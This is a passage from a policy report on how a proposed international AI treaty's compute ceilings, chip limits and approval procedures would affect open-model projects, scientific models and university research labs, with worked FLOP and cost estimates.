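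A model's parameter count is a poor guide to how close it comes to the ceilings. BLOOM has 22 times as many parameters as Apertus 8B but took about half the compute, because developers in 2022 trained on far less text. Training on more text has since raised the compute used for even small models. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, estimates that the Chinese company Alibaba used 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP for Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with only 8 billion parameters. A university that matched that recipe would exceed MIRI's ceiling with a model small enough to run on a single GPU.

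The size of these runs would not be a problem under the plans by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre, but their hardware could be. Apertus ran on up to 4,096 GPUs, enough to need a licence under both plans. *Olmo 3* describes a cluster of 1,024 H100s, far above Miotti and colleagues' licensing level of about 100 and just above Aguirre's level of about 1,000.

### Updates to existing models

MIRI's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training would affect open projects as much as the ceiling on new models. In October 2026 the Apertus team published an update that enables both models to understand images and sound and extends their maximum input to 262,144 tokens, four times the earlier maximum. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 70B model was trained on about 2 trillion additional tokens and the 8B model on about 4 trillion. By the usual rule, the 70B update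 took 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP and the 8B update took 1.9 × 10^23. Both exceed the limit, the larger by a factor of about eight.

The two limits together have an odd effect on the smaller update. Apertus 8B and its update took about 9.1 × 10^23 FLOP in total, which is below the Strict Threshold. With the inspectors' approval, the team could have trained a new model on all the data at once, but it could not have trained its existing model on the last part of the data. The rule is meant to stop people from strengthening powerful models that are already public, but it would also restrict a consortium that improves its own model in stages.

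Reinforcement learning runs are harder to compare with the limit. After releasing Olmo 3, Ai2 continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs to produce Olmo 3.1. The extension took about 113,000 GPU-hours, or 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP at 40% utilization. But in this kind of training the model spends much of its time writing answers for a program to grade, and utilization during that time is usually well below 40%. At 25%, the total would be almost exactly 10^23 FLOP. Whether Olmo 3.1 was within the limit would depend on the run's actual utilization, which developers rarely publish, and on whether inspectors counted the writing of answers as training.

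The FLOP limits in MIRI's agreement cover only training, so they would not count the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is text that one model writes so that developers can train another on it. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* reports that Ai2 used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on Frontier, an American government supercomputer, to generate such text for Olmo 3. Frontier's chips are slower than H100s, so these hours aren't directly comparable to H100-hours, but generating the text was clearly a major part of the project.

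### Biology and weather models

The scientific models most likely to exceed a FLOP limit are in biology, where researchers train models on DNA or protein sequences much as others train them on text.

The Arc Institute, a nonprofit, worked with Nvidia and several universities to train Evo 2, a model of DNA. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters, which works out to about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. ESM3, a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale, has 98 billion parameters and took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP by the company's count. MIRI's agreement would have banned both, though ESM3 only just exceeds the threshold.

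Weather models need much less compute. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, which makes ten-day global forecasts, in about four weeks on 32 of Google's TPU v4 chips. At 40% utilization, that is 8.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, an intergovernmental body, trained its own AI forecasting model in about a week on 64 A100s, or 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP. Both runs fall below the Monitored Threshold, but not by much, and a successor with finer geographical detail could easily exceed it. Training the European model would still have required a monitored facility, because 64 A100s are as fast as 20 H100s.

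Better methods may bring some of the biological work back below the thresholds. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes MarinDNA, a DNA model with 1 billion parameters, as competitive with Evo 2's largest version after about 1,980 times less training compute. Based on the estimate above for Evo 2, that would be around 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP, about a ninth of the Monitored Threshold. The comparison comes from MarinDNA's developers, and the model may not match Evo 2 on every task. If the comparison holds up, work that seemed to require a run above MIRI's ceiling in 2025 could be done in 2026 with about as much compute as four A100s provide in a month.

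### Public supercomputer time

When academics want more compute than their own laboratory has, most apply for time on a public supercomputer. Britain's AI Research Resource offers time on two machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. Its introductory route, for newcomers and people testing their methods, offers up to 10,000 GPU-hours within three months, according to a notice that Startup Networks reposted. A larger route, which Startup Networks also lists, gives 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours over six months, and neither route provides money.

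At 40% utilization on H100-class chips such as Isambard-AI's, these allocations convert as follows.

| Allocation | GPU-hours | FLOP | Average GPUs in constant use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory route, maximum | 10,000 | 1.4 × 10^22 | 5 |
| Larger route, minimum | 50,000 | 7 × 10^22 | 11 |
| Larger route, maximum | 150,000 | 2.1 × 10^23 | 34 |
| Apertus 70B on Alps, for comparison | about 6 million | 6.7 × 10^24 | not fixed (2,048 to 4,096 at a time) |

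Even the introductory route provides enough compute for one run above the Monitored Threshold, if a team spends 70% of its hours on that run. The largest standard allocation is just over a fifth of what a run would need to reach the Strict Threshold. Training a model like Apertus requires a different arrangement. Apertus was trained with a grant of 40 times the British maximum under a national programme, the Swiss AI Initiative.

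Researchers in the United States can get publicly funded computing time through several programmes. Allen and Taufer describe ACCESS, a National Science Foundation (NSF) programme that has served more than 2,000 institutions with allocations ranging from small, quickly approved ones to large, competitive ones. The current award for ACCESS ends in 2027, so its arrangements may soon change. The pilot of the National AI Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, and in September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million for a centre that will work out how a permanent version should operate. Between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive universities used about three-quarters of the computing time on these national resources.

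The largest American commitment to open models, separate from these programmes, is the $152 million that the NSF and Nvidia awarded Ai2 to build open AI models and infrastructure for science. Ai2 announced in May 2026 (*Open by design*) that the first computing systems were running. A tenth of that sum would rent about 5.5 million H100-hours at October's price, nearly as many GPU-hours as Apertus took. So public funders in at least two countries are already paying for work on a scale that MIRI's agreement would forbid.

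Most allocations support many experiments, so their totals exaggerate how large the individual runs are. *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to choose the mixture of data for training a language model, gives an unusually complete breakdown. The whole project took about 51,000 GPU-hours on chips like those in Alps and Isambard-AI, including preliminary work and failed jobs, which is roughly 7 × 10^22 FLOP. The team spent it on more than 7,000 runs:

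- 7,168 very small models, with between 30 million and 100 million parameters, which took about 6,600 GPU-hours in all.
- 34 models with 1 billion parameters, to check that the mixtures chosen with the small models also worked at a larger size. Each took between 233 and 272 GPU-hours.
- 10 models with 4 billion parameters, at about 1,700 GPU-hours each.

The rest went to testing the models and to work that was left out of the paper. Each of the largest runs used 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP, about a fifth of the Monitored Threshold, although the project as a whole used seven times the threshold. MIRI's draft counts a search over training settings as one run, but even if an inspector treated all the very small models as one such search, they would total about 9 × 10^21 FLOP, just under the threshold. The project would easily exceed a ceiling on an experiment's combined compute.

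### What researchers gain from fully open models

Outsiders can test a company's finished model, but they usually can't tell whether it worked out an answer or was trained on it. Researchers who know what is in the training data can check, and they can even plant something in the data and look for its effects.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested whether Apertus would repeat its training text word for word, which can infringe copyright or expose private information. They inserted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, into the training data between 1 and 128 times each. They trained the model with a technique called Goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of what the model learns to predict, so that it never learns a complete passage. After training, they gave the model the beginning of a passage and compared its continuation with the original. With this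 technique, continuations of inserted passages were no closer to the original than continuations of books that hadn't been inserted, even after 128 repetitions.

The 22 exceptions among 10,672 passages all came from famous works, such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible. The team could find out why because it had the training data, which contained many other copies of these works with different line breaks or spacing. Under Goldfish loss, the 50 tokens before a token determine whether it is left out, so a small difference in layout can change which tokens are hidden. Tokens hidden in one copy were visible in another, and the model could learn the whole passage. Someone with only the finished model would have seen that it could recite Shakespeare, but not that the protection had a specific and perhaps fixable flaw.

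Intermediate checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, help researchers see when an ability or a fault appeared. Xu and colleagues released separate checkpoints for each stage of training after pre-training, so others can compare the model before and after reinforcement learning, for example. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a similar release for a smaller model, with checkpoints from six stages. Ai2 also publishes its training logs, according to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, an account by one of the model's developers.

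The third benefit is that other people can repeat the training, or change one thing and see what happens. In practice they do this with small models. Retraining Apertus would take another 6 million GPU-hours, so its openness is useful mainly for inspection. By contrast, *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which studies how closely the internal patterns of language models resemble activity in the human brain, used models that anyone can retrain in 10 to 11 hours on one modest GPU. Each took less than 10^19 FLOP, a thousandth of the Monitored Threshold. This let the team repeat the training with different random starting points, a basic check against chance results that almost nobody can do with a large model.

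Large open projects also provide tested recipes for small experiments. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) borrowed training set-ups from Olmo 3 and Marin, among others, and applied them to much smaller models. One model had 486 million parameters and trained on 8 billion tokens, which took about 2 × 10^19 FLOP. The team trained three copies for each set-up to measure how much results varied by chance.

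### What smaller models can and cannot replace

If a ceiling ended the largest open runs, researchers could still do a good deal with smaller ones, such as choosing designs. The Apertus team first tested its changes to architecture and training method on models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. The changes improved efficiency by 30% to 40% there, and the team then used them in a model with 70 billion parameters.

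Researchers can also use small models to predict some properties of large ones. Marin's Delphi is a set of models, inspired by Pythia, that range from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. Marin's *About Delphi* describes how the team used the smaller models to forecast the largest one's final loss, a measure of its prediction error, before training it. The forecast was within 0.2% and needed 300 times less compute than the run itself. Marin made a similar public forecast for its 535-billion-parameter model, also from runs 300 times smaller, which works out at about 8 × 10^21 FLOP. Under MIRI's agreement, those smaller runs would have needed no approval, but training the 535-billion-parameter model would have been illegal.

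Faults in training are less predictable. When Marin enlarged the recipe for its 8-billion-parameter model to 32 billion, the loss jumped upwards much more often than it had at the smaller size. According to Marin's public account of the run, outside experts disagreed about whether the model was doomed, and the team had to change the architecture partway through. Problems with very large clusters are also hard to reproduce on a few chips. The Apertus team lost time to slow storage, a fault in the software that controls the GPUs and a flaw in the operating system that crashed whole machines.

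Still, a team that knows what to look for can provoke some of these faults with little compute. Before launching Marin's newest model, Dial and his colleagues trained a small one with 9 × 10^18 FLOP and raised one of its learning rates, which control how far each step changes the parameters. At the planned rate, the worst spike in the size of the adjustments was about 6 times the typical value. It was about 60 times the typical value when the rate was 20% higher, and about 700 times when the rate was 40% higher. The test revealed a weakness in the design, which they fixed. Another fault appeared in about one run in ten, roughly once every 10,000 steps, so they found it only by running many tests. Marin's two previous large runs, both around 10^23 FLOP, had no spikes. However, much of the knowledge behind this work came from the troubled 32-billion-parameter run, which was above the Strict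 Threshold.

Studying how a model learns to reason through hard problems, use tools or deceive its users requires a model that can do these things reasonably well, so small models that lack these abilities are least useful here. The compute needed to train a capable enough model is changing quickly. Marin's Snowball, released in October 2026, took about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) reports that, before any later refinement, Snowball outperformed Marin 32B on the tests published with Marin 32B, using a tenth of the compute. It places the finished version of Snowball nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size.

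Snowball suggests that open projects could keep producing useful research models below the Strict Threshold, if inspectors approved them. Below the Monitored Threshold, they would have a twelfth of the compute Snowball took, which is enough to train a model with 1.7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. Researchers could also keep studying Apertus, Olmo 3 and Marin's newest model, because MIRI's agreement allows people to keep using existing models. But those models would age, and nobody could legally train a fully open successor on the same scale.

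## What would the rules change for a university laboratory?

Most laboratories have no plans to train a successor to Apertus, so a ban on runs of that size would have little direct effect on them. The level of the ceiling still matters to them, as do the list of permitted training methods and the limit on unmonitored chips in MIRI's agreement. The last two would affect university research that uses well under 10^24 FLOP.

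### Ceilings from 10^26 to 10^20 FLOP

The table shows what one run at each level requires. The hours and times assume 40% utilization, and the costs use the October 2026 rental prices of $2.74 to $3.53 per H100-hour. The last column gives examples of work that each ceiling would stop but one ten times higher would allow.

| Ceiling (FLOP) | H100-hours | Rental cost | Time on four A100s | Work stopped |
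|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 70 million | $190–250 million | 6,300 years | The largest commercial models |
| 10^25 | 7 million | $19–25 million | 630 years | Earlier leading commercial models, such as GPT-4 |
| 10^24 | 700,000 | $1.9–2.5 million | 63 years | The largest open models, such as Apertus 70B and Olmo 3 32B |
| 10^23 | 70,000 | $190,000–250,000 | 6.3 years | Smaller open models, such as Apertus 8B and BLOOM |
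| 10^22 | 7,000 | $19,000–25,000 | 232 days | A laboratory's most ambitious runs; Pythia 12B |
| 10^21 | 700 | $1,900–2,500 | 23 days | AI weather models; month-long runs on typical academic hardware |
| 10^20 | 70 | $190–250 | 2.3 days | Week-long runs on typical academic hardware |

At 20% utilization, all the hours, costs and times would double.

A ceiling of 10^25 FLOP or more would affect only large companies. MIRI estimates that about 30 models were above that level as of 2025, and none of the public and nonprofit projects described above has reached it. A ceiling between 10^24 and 10^25 would begin to affect open model builders, and one at 10^23 would have ruled out almost every well-known open language model of recent years.

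Lowering the limit from 10^23 to 10^22 FLOP would next affect well-equipped laboratories. Few groups would miss the chance to do a run of 10^23 FLOP, because it would use up most of a $300,000 grant. But any group with an eight-GPU server could do a run of 10^22 FLOP if it were willing to wait. Lowering the limit from 10^21 to 10^20 FLOP would affect ordinary papers. At 10^20 FLOP, a researcher with four A100s would have to stop a run after little more than two days.

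These boundaries apply to a limit on each run. A limit on a project's combined compute would start to affect ordinary work at roughly ten times these levels.

### A laboratory under MIRI's agreement

A hypothetical machine learning group has one professor and six doctoral students. It owns a server with eight H100s and two older servers with four A100s each, and keeps them in a machine room it shares with other departments.

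Most of the group's experiments use less than 10^22 FLOP, so a student could start one without getting approval or telling anyone. The H100 server takes 37 days to perform 10^22 operations, which is enough compute to train a model with 7 billion parameters on about 230 billion tokens.

Now suppose that a student wants to train a model with 3 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens. This takes 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 66 days on the H100 server, and it falls in the monitored range. Under the procedure that Scher and colleagues drafted, the following would happen:

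1. The group's government reports the planned run to the treaty's technical body. The report includes all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. The body's staff may ask for further documents, and they can refuse the run if they don't get enough access to the data.
2. Inspectors representing the United States and China come to the place where the training will happen. Both countries' inspectors must agree in writing before it starts, and either side can refuse or demand changes. They also check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, the AI Technique Whitelist.
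3. The technical body approves in advance a set of small changes that the group may make during training. The group reports each change that it makes.
4. During the run, the body can ask for copies of the partly trained model. If it sees worrying abilities or behaviour, it can order a pause. The order can cover a whole class of runs, so the group might have to stop because of something that happened in another laboratory.

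The third step could cause more trouble than it seems to. A new architecture partway through a run, like the one Marin's 32-billion-parameter model needed, is not a small change, so the group would presumably have to pause the run and wait for new approval.

The outright bans would hardly affect this group. Its H100 server would need ten years to reach 10^24 FLOP and about one year to reach the separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of an existing model.

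### New training methods

The approved list matters more because it covers nearly everything that machine learning researchers try to improve. Scher and colleagues include model architectures, training algorithms, optimizers (the procedures that adjust a model's parameters), and methods for dividing text into tokens, selecting or generating data, and spreading work across chips. They leave out methods that don't change a model's parameters, such as better prompts.

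MIRI says that monitored runs could use algorithms from before the agreement. Inspectors would flag any algorithm invented later, since it would suggest that somebody had broken the restrictions on research.

A university lab therefore can't study a new training method in the monitored range. Suppose the student has invented an optimizer and wants to compare it with the standard one on the 3-billion-parameter model. The comparison needs a run with each optimizer, but the inspectors could approve only the run with the standard one and would have to refuse the other. The effective limit for this kind of work is 10^22 FLOP, one hundredth of the Strict Threshold.

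The technical body could add the new optimizer to the list. But the evidence would have to come from runs below 10^22 FLOP, and many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in larger ones. The body would also have a reason to reject the most successful methods, because the agreement is meant to prevent methods that greatly reduce the compute needed for a capable model.

Nor is all work below 10^22 FLOP free of restrictions. The draft also restricts some research by subject, at any scale, including:

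- improvements to the training of general-purpose AI that would significantly raise its abilities or dramatically cut the compute it needs
- methods for training across many sites that would let people develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities
- the design of faster or more efficient AI chips

A division of the technical body would class each restricted activity as either controlled (monitored) or banned. Governments would also have to stop people from funding, supervising, teaching or publishing banned research, so a professor could be responsible for a student's project.

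An optimizer that saves 5% of training compute would probably be acceptable, but one that saves 90% probably wouldn't, and the student can't know how much an optimizer will save before running the experiment. The draft makes the division responsible for answering such questions, so the group could ask for a ruling, but the division would have to guess the result. The draft also requires countries to set up a secure way to report and contain restricted discoveries made by accident.

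The rules explicitly permit work on a specific application, such as medical diagnosis, climate modelling or drug discovery, as long as it doesn't advance general abilities. In the monitored range, though, even this work would have to use listed methods.

The list applies to a method regardless of its purpose. If, after the treaty began, somebody found a better way than Goldfish loss to stop a model from reciting its training text, nobody could use it in a new model the size of Apertus 8B until the technical body listed it or granted an exception.

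The group could still do useful work in the monitored range with inspectors' consent. It could train a known design on a neglected language or on scientific data, repeat another group's training run to check the result, or plant passages in the training data to study their effects.

### The limit on chips

The group's hardware is within MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. An A100 is about 0.32 times as fast as an H100, so the three servers together equal about 10.5 H100s. A second H100 server would bring the total to 18.5, above the limit. The draft also allows the technical body to lower the limit to eight chips, which the group's current hardware would exceed.

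But the group's own total matters less than where the servers are. Scher and colleagues define a cluster as any set of chips that are in the same place, have a combined bandwidth between machines above 25 gigabits per second, or are networked to work together. One of their examples is three eight-GPU H100 servers in the same building. The group shares its machine room with other departments, so all their chips count together. The treaty also forbids splitting up an existing cluster to escape the rule.

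Central university clusters are often far above the limit. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (Kitaeff, Betbeder-Matibet and colleagues, 2025) reports data from eight universities and CSIRO, the national science agency, as of October 2024. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) describes a US university cluster with 319 A100s. The table converts the clusters whose chips are known well enough.

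| Cluster | GPUs | H100-equivalents | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIRO (Virga) | 444 H100s | 444 | 28 times the limit |
| University of Melbourne | 408, of which 80% are A100s and 15% H100s | About 167 | 10 times the limit |
| American cluster studied by Sheinberg and colleagues | 319 A100s | About 100 | 6 times the limit |
| University of Adelaide | 200 A100s | About 63 | 4 times the limit |
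| University of Sydney | 108 V100s | About 14 | Just below |
| University of Western Australia | 38 of various types | At most 12 | Below |

The other four Australian universities had between 114 and 490 GPUs of mixed types, and probably exceed the limit too. Sydney was below the limit only because its chips were old. Replacing them one for one with A100s would give it twice the permitted amount.

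German clusters are harder to convert because the available data give processor cores, not GPUs. Roth and Posner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany*, found 87 clusters at 63 of the 102 institutions they examined. Fifteen of these consist mainly of GPUs, and 14 of the 87 are on the Top500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers. MIRI's draft gives "every supercomputer" as an example of what the chip limit covers, so at least those 14 would need to be in declared facilities. Some clusters made up mostly of ordinary processors might also be covered, because the draft's notes apply the limit to any chips that could be configured to train or run AI.

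Routine purchases can push even a small cluster over the threshold. *Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (2026) describes machines in Austria that humanities scholars share. The main site, in Graz, has 12 H200s, which are similar to H100s but have more memory, and eight cheaper cards. Together these equal about 14 H100s at Nvidia's rated speeds. Seven more of the cheaper cards, now on order, would raise the total to about 17.

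MIRI's comparison of 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university lab is reasonable for a single research group, but it understates the size of the machines that most academics share. The largest shared machine in this report's sources, described in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026), has 880 GPUs.

Individual users get little of this computing power. In Australia, Kitaeff and colleagues counted an average of 355 GPUs for every 1,000 active users, or about one for every three people. On the American cluster, users requested a single GPU for 95% of jobs. In the ten days that Sheinberg and colleagues analysed, chemists and chemical engineers reserved 61% of the GPU time, and computer scientists reserved 5%. Monitoring would therefore mainly affect people who don't work in AI research departments.

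Monitoring a machine like this still makes sense, because one team using all 319 chips at 40% utilization would reach 10^22 FLOP in three days and 10^24 in under ten months. A treaty that ignored university clusters would leave a lot of computing capacity available for forbidden training.

### Life on a monitored cluster

A country would have 120 days from the start of the treaty to put its larger clusters in declared facilities and register every chip in them, with serial numbers where available. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days. Anyone moving AI chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval, except in an emergency. Broken chips would count as working until the technical body certified their destruction, and salvaging parts would need its permission.

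Large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners. Smaller clusters might have to move to a larger facility, where their owners would use them over the internet. Scher and colleagues don't consider this very burdensome because people already use cloud computers that way. They are right about most academics, who already log in to their university's cluster from their desks. But the move would be an obstacle for researchers who study the machines themselves, for example by rewiring the network or measuring the power each server draws.

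Monitoring at the declared facilities could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and statements from the operator about what the chips are doing. Inspectors might also rerun some jobs to check those statements. The American cluster received 7,399 jobs in ten days, so its operator would need software to prepare the statements.

The technical body could also limit the speed of the connections between chips, because training needs faster connections than running a finished model does. This is a sensible way to control a data centre that only serves existing models, but on a university cluster it would also slow legal training runs that use several machines.

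A run below 10^22 FLOP needs no approval wherever it takes place, but inspectors still monitor the chips if it runs on a declared cluster. A student's experiment is free of supervision only on a small, separate cluster. Many academics would therefore notice the treaty's chip limit first, even if they never came close to a FLOP threshold.

The other plans with hardware limits would restrict universities much less. Miotti and colleagues would require a licence for clusters of about 100 H100s or more. CSIRO's and Melbourne's clusters in the table would need one, but the American cluster is slightly too small. Aguirre's threshold of about 1,000 H100s is higher than any of these clusters would reach.

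### When several runs count as one

The group's students rarely know at the start how many runs a project will need, since they choose each experiment based on earlier results. This doesn't matter if the limit applies to each run separately. If related runs counted together, a project could pass 10^22 FLOP halfway through, too late to file the report that the treaty requires before training begins. A cautious group would either apply for permission at the start of every large project or stop early.

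MIRI's draft creates this problem only for large searches over training settings, which it counts as one run. It leaves open how many trials make a search large, and whether a student who tries 20 settings in March and 20 more in June has done one search or two. Regulators need some rule of this kind, because otherwise a developer could split a forbidden run into short stages and call each one a separate run.

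A stricter rule would count all the compute used to make a model, including the training of any earlier model it was built from. Under that rule, if a student spent an afternoon fine-tuning Apertus 70B, the count would start at 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP. MIRI avoids this by setting a separate limit for further training.

### The cost of waiting

Nobody has tried MIRI's approval procedure, and the draft sets no deadline for a decision. The closest existing comparison is the way that universities allocate computing time. Roth and Posner recorded the conditions for using each of the 87 German clusters:

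| Condition for access | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Application tied to a research project | 49 |
| Proposal that goes through peer review | 12 |
| Only certain research groups | 10 |
| Simple request | 9 |
| Fully or partly open to all members of the institution | 7 |

Sixty-one of the 87 (70%) already require an application or a proposal, and academics are used to asking before they compute. However, one successful application usually covers many runs, and it doesn't require two foreign governments to approve the code. A group turned down by one computing centre can also apply to another. These counts don't measure how long applications take.

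There is some evidence that even short waits affect what researchers do. On the American cluster, the median single-GPU job waited nearly two hours, while the median multi-GPU job waited two days. Sheinberg and colleagues suggest that the longer wait may be one reason so few users ask for more than one GPU, although the difficulty of programming several GPUs could also explain it. If a two-day wait discourages people, a wait of several weeks would probably lead many groups to keep their runs just below 10^22 FLOP.

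The median project in the survey by Hao and colleagues took 123 days. A review that held up all other work would lengthen such a project by 11% if the review took two weeks, 24% if it took a month and 73% if it took three months. A group with its own server would lose less, because it could run smaller experiments in the meantime. A group that had already rented eight H100s would pay about $530 a day for them at October's lower price. A month's wait would cost it nearly $16,000, almost as much as a run of 10^22 FLOP.

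The rules could hurt students on short projects the most. Roth and Posner note that applications tied to a research project could already be an obstacle for students who need a cluster for their thesis. A master's student with six months to finish couldn't safely plan a monitored run.

The group might not have to pay for the inspections, because the draft funds the technical body's regular budget with contributions from the United States, China and any later members of the governing council. But the group would still have to prepare the code, data and paperwork, and a fixed procedure adds proportionally most to the cost of the smallest runs it covers. If the preparation took $10,000 worth of staff time (an assumption, since there is no experience to go on), it would add 40% to 50% to the cost of a run of 10^22 FLOP but only about 0.5% to the cost of a run of 10^24 FLOP.

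Researchers would also have to predict accurately how much compute they would use. They are bad at predicting running times. Sheinberg and colleagues found that only about a fifth of jobs ran for between half and twice the time requested, and that 34% reached their time limit, though some users meant their jobs to run until the limit. Total FLOP is easier to predict, apart from the extra used by failed runs and restarts.

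### The cost of disclosure

Since a monitored run can use only known methods, the most sensitive thing a laboratory would have to show inspectors is usually its data, such as a hospital's patient records. The draft requires supervised and logged access, forbids unauthorized copying and bars inspectors from taking storage devices or data away. These protections are serious, but they don't settle whether privacy law or the patients' consent allows officials from the United States and China to read the records. If the officials aren't allowed to, the technical body may refuse the run.

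Some universities keep their own clusters partly to avoid such problems. Kitaeff and colleagues write that one benefit of local machines in Australia is compliance with data sovereignty rules, which govern where data may be held and who may access it. Under the treaty, an Australian university that wanted to train on sensitive Australian data would need written consent from American and Chinese inspectors. The Australian government would have no equivalent say unless it joined the council.

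Researchers might also have to disclose information about themselves. To check that nobody is doing banned research, the draft suggests interviewing people in neighbouring fields, tracking where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues believe that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the restricted research, and that hundreds of them are critical to the most advanced systems. They also cite an estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Few academics would be interviewed if "neighbouring fields" meant only the smallest of these groups, but the professor and all six students could be if it included everyone at the conferences.

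## Would a ceiling that spares universities still slow AI?

A ceiling that spares universities would probably still slow AI, because it would stop companies from training ever-larger models. It would do much less to stop people from finding better algorithms. Many of the methods in today's language models came from experiments that a university could have afforded, and better methods let developers do more with the compute the law allows.

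### What past innovations took to develop

The most direct evidence comes from Barnett, who listed 36 pre-training innovations that the developers of two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had used or taken as inspiration. He estimated the total compute used for the paper that introduced each innovation and, where the papers gave enough detail, also recorded the speed of the hardware.

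Nine of the innovations took a negligible amount of compute. Eight of those nine, including ZeRO, do a mathematically identical calculation more efficiently. The other 27 innovations took between 2 × 10^18 and 4 × 10^23 FLOP. The table gives some examples.

| Innovation | Purpose | Developed in | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW (2017) | Long the standard optimizer for language models | A university | 1.8 × 10^19 |
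| Transformer (2017) | The basic design of language models | A company | 4.0 × 10^19 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Compares tokens with one another faster, using less memory | A university | 6.2 × 10^20 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | Show how to divide compute between a larger model and more data | A company | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| Multi-token prediction (2024) | Trains a model to predict several tokens at once | A company | 3.9 × 10^23 |

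Barnett then worked out how many of the 36 innovations researchers could have developed under various caps. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2 in 2019, on the order of 10^21 FLOP, would have ruled out only about half, as would a hardware cap of eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

Sorting his catalog by the ceilings discussed earlier supports that conclusion for the past, but less clearly for recent work.

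| Cap on the total compute behind an innovation | Allowed, of all 36 | Allowed, of 28 from before 2024 | Allowed, of 8 from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 36 | 28 | 8 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 29 | 26 | 3 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 24 | 23 | 1 |
| 10^21 FLOP | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| 10^20 FLOP | 14 | 14 | 0 |

A cap at MIRI's Strict Threshold would have stopped none of these innovations. A cap at 10^20 FLOP would have interrupted a week-long run on typical academic hardware but still allowed the transformer. The compute figures are totals for whole papers, so a limit on each run would have stopped even fewer innovations.

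However, seven of the eight innovations from 2024 took more than 10^22 FLOP, compared with five of the 28 earlier ones. Barnett found that among innovations that needed more than a negligible amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. Computing speed per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips can't explain the whole increase. If the trend continued, the median innovation of this kind would take 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and a cap at that level might then slow progress.

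This could mean discoveries that need little compute are running out. It could also mean researchers ran larger experiments because they had larger machines, which Barnett thinks is at least part of the explanation. His figures record how much compute researchers used, which may be more than they needed. Under a cap, they would probably have run smaller experiments and abandoned the unpromising ones sooner.

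Other limitations of the catalog make innovation look as if it took less compute than it did. Besides failed runs, the catalog leaves out the earlier research that each paper built on and most of the later experiments that showed a method still worked at a larger scale. It also leaves out post-training, the stages such as reinforcement learning that follow pre-training, and anything that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic invented and kept secret. It gives every innovation equal weight, so the transformer counts the same as a program for splitting text into tokens.

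Universities developed seven of the 36 innovations, and six of those seven took less than 10^21 FLOP. The seventh, a study of finishing a model's training on high-quality data, took 1.25 × 10^23 FLOP. A limit high enough to permit ordinary academic work would therefore also permit future innovations like AdamW or FlashAttention, which companies could use in their largest models.

The limit on chips would have affected eight of the 23 innovations for which Barnett found hardware figures. The other 15 needed no more than 16 H100-equivalents, MIRI's limit for unmonitored chips. The eight are all techniques for training large models more efficiently, mostly by spreading the work across many chips. Researchers could still develop such techniques under the agreement, but inspectors would monitor the chips.

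### Discoveries that depend on scale

A method that can be discovered with little compute may still need a lot of compute to be useful. If this is true of most of the important methods, a ceiling on large runs would slow AI more than Barnett's catalog suggests.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, set out to explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. That estimate comes from the same research as the threefold yearly improvement that MIRI relies on. Gundlach and colleagues measured each innovation by its compute-equivalent gain. A gain of 3 means a developer using the new method needs a third of the compute to reach the same result.

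The researchers first changed one component of a small transformer at a time. Most changes improved efficiency by a factor of less than 2. Together, the changes they tested made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading design before the transformer. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Even with generous allowances for innovations they didn't test, the total gain was less than 100-fold, far below 22,000.

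Next, they trained transformers and LSTMs of different sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. It was 7.9-fold at one level of prediction error and 29-fold at a lower level, which takes more compute to reach. On logarithmic axes, each design's error falls along a roughly straight line, and the transformer's line is steeper, so the gap keeps widening.

Extending the lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which the team took as typical of notable models in 2023, gives these gains:

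- 352-fold from replacing LSTMs with early transformers
- 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and data
- 2.6-fold from all the improvements that help equally at every scale

These factors multiply to about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the two innovations that depend on compute account for 88% of the total. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, could substantially slow algorithmic progress. Developers would lose some of the benefit of methods they already had and might never notice methods that help only in large runs.

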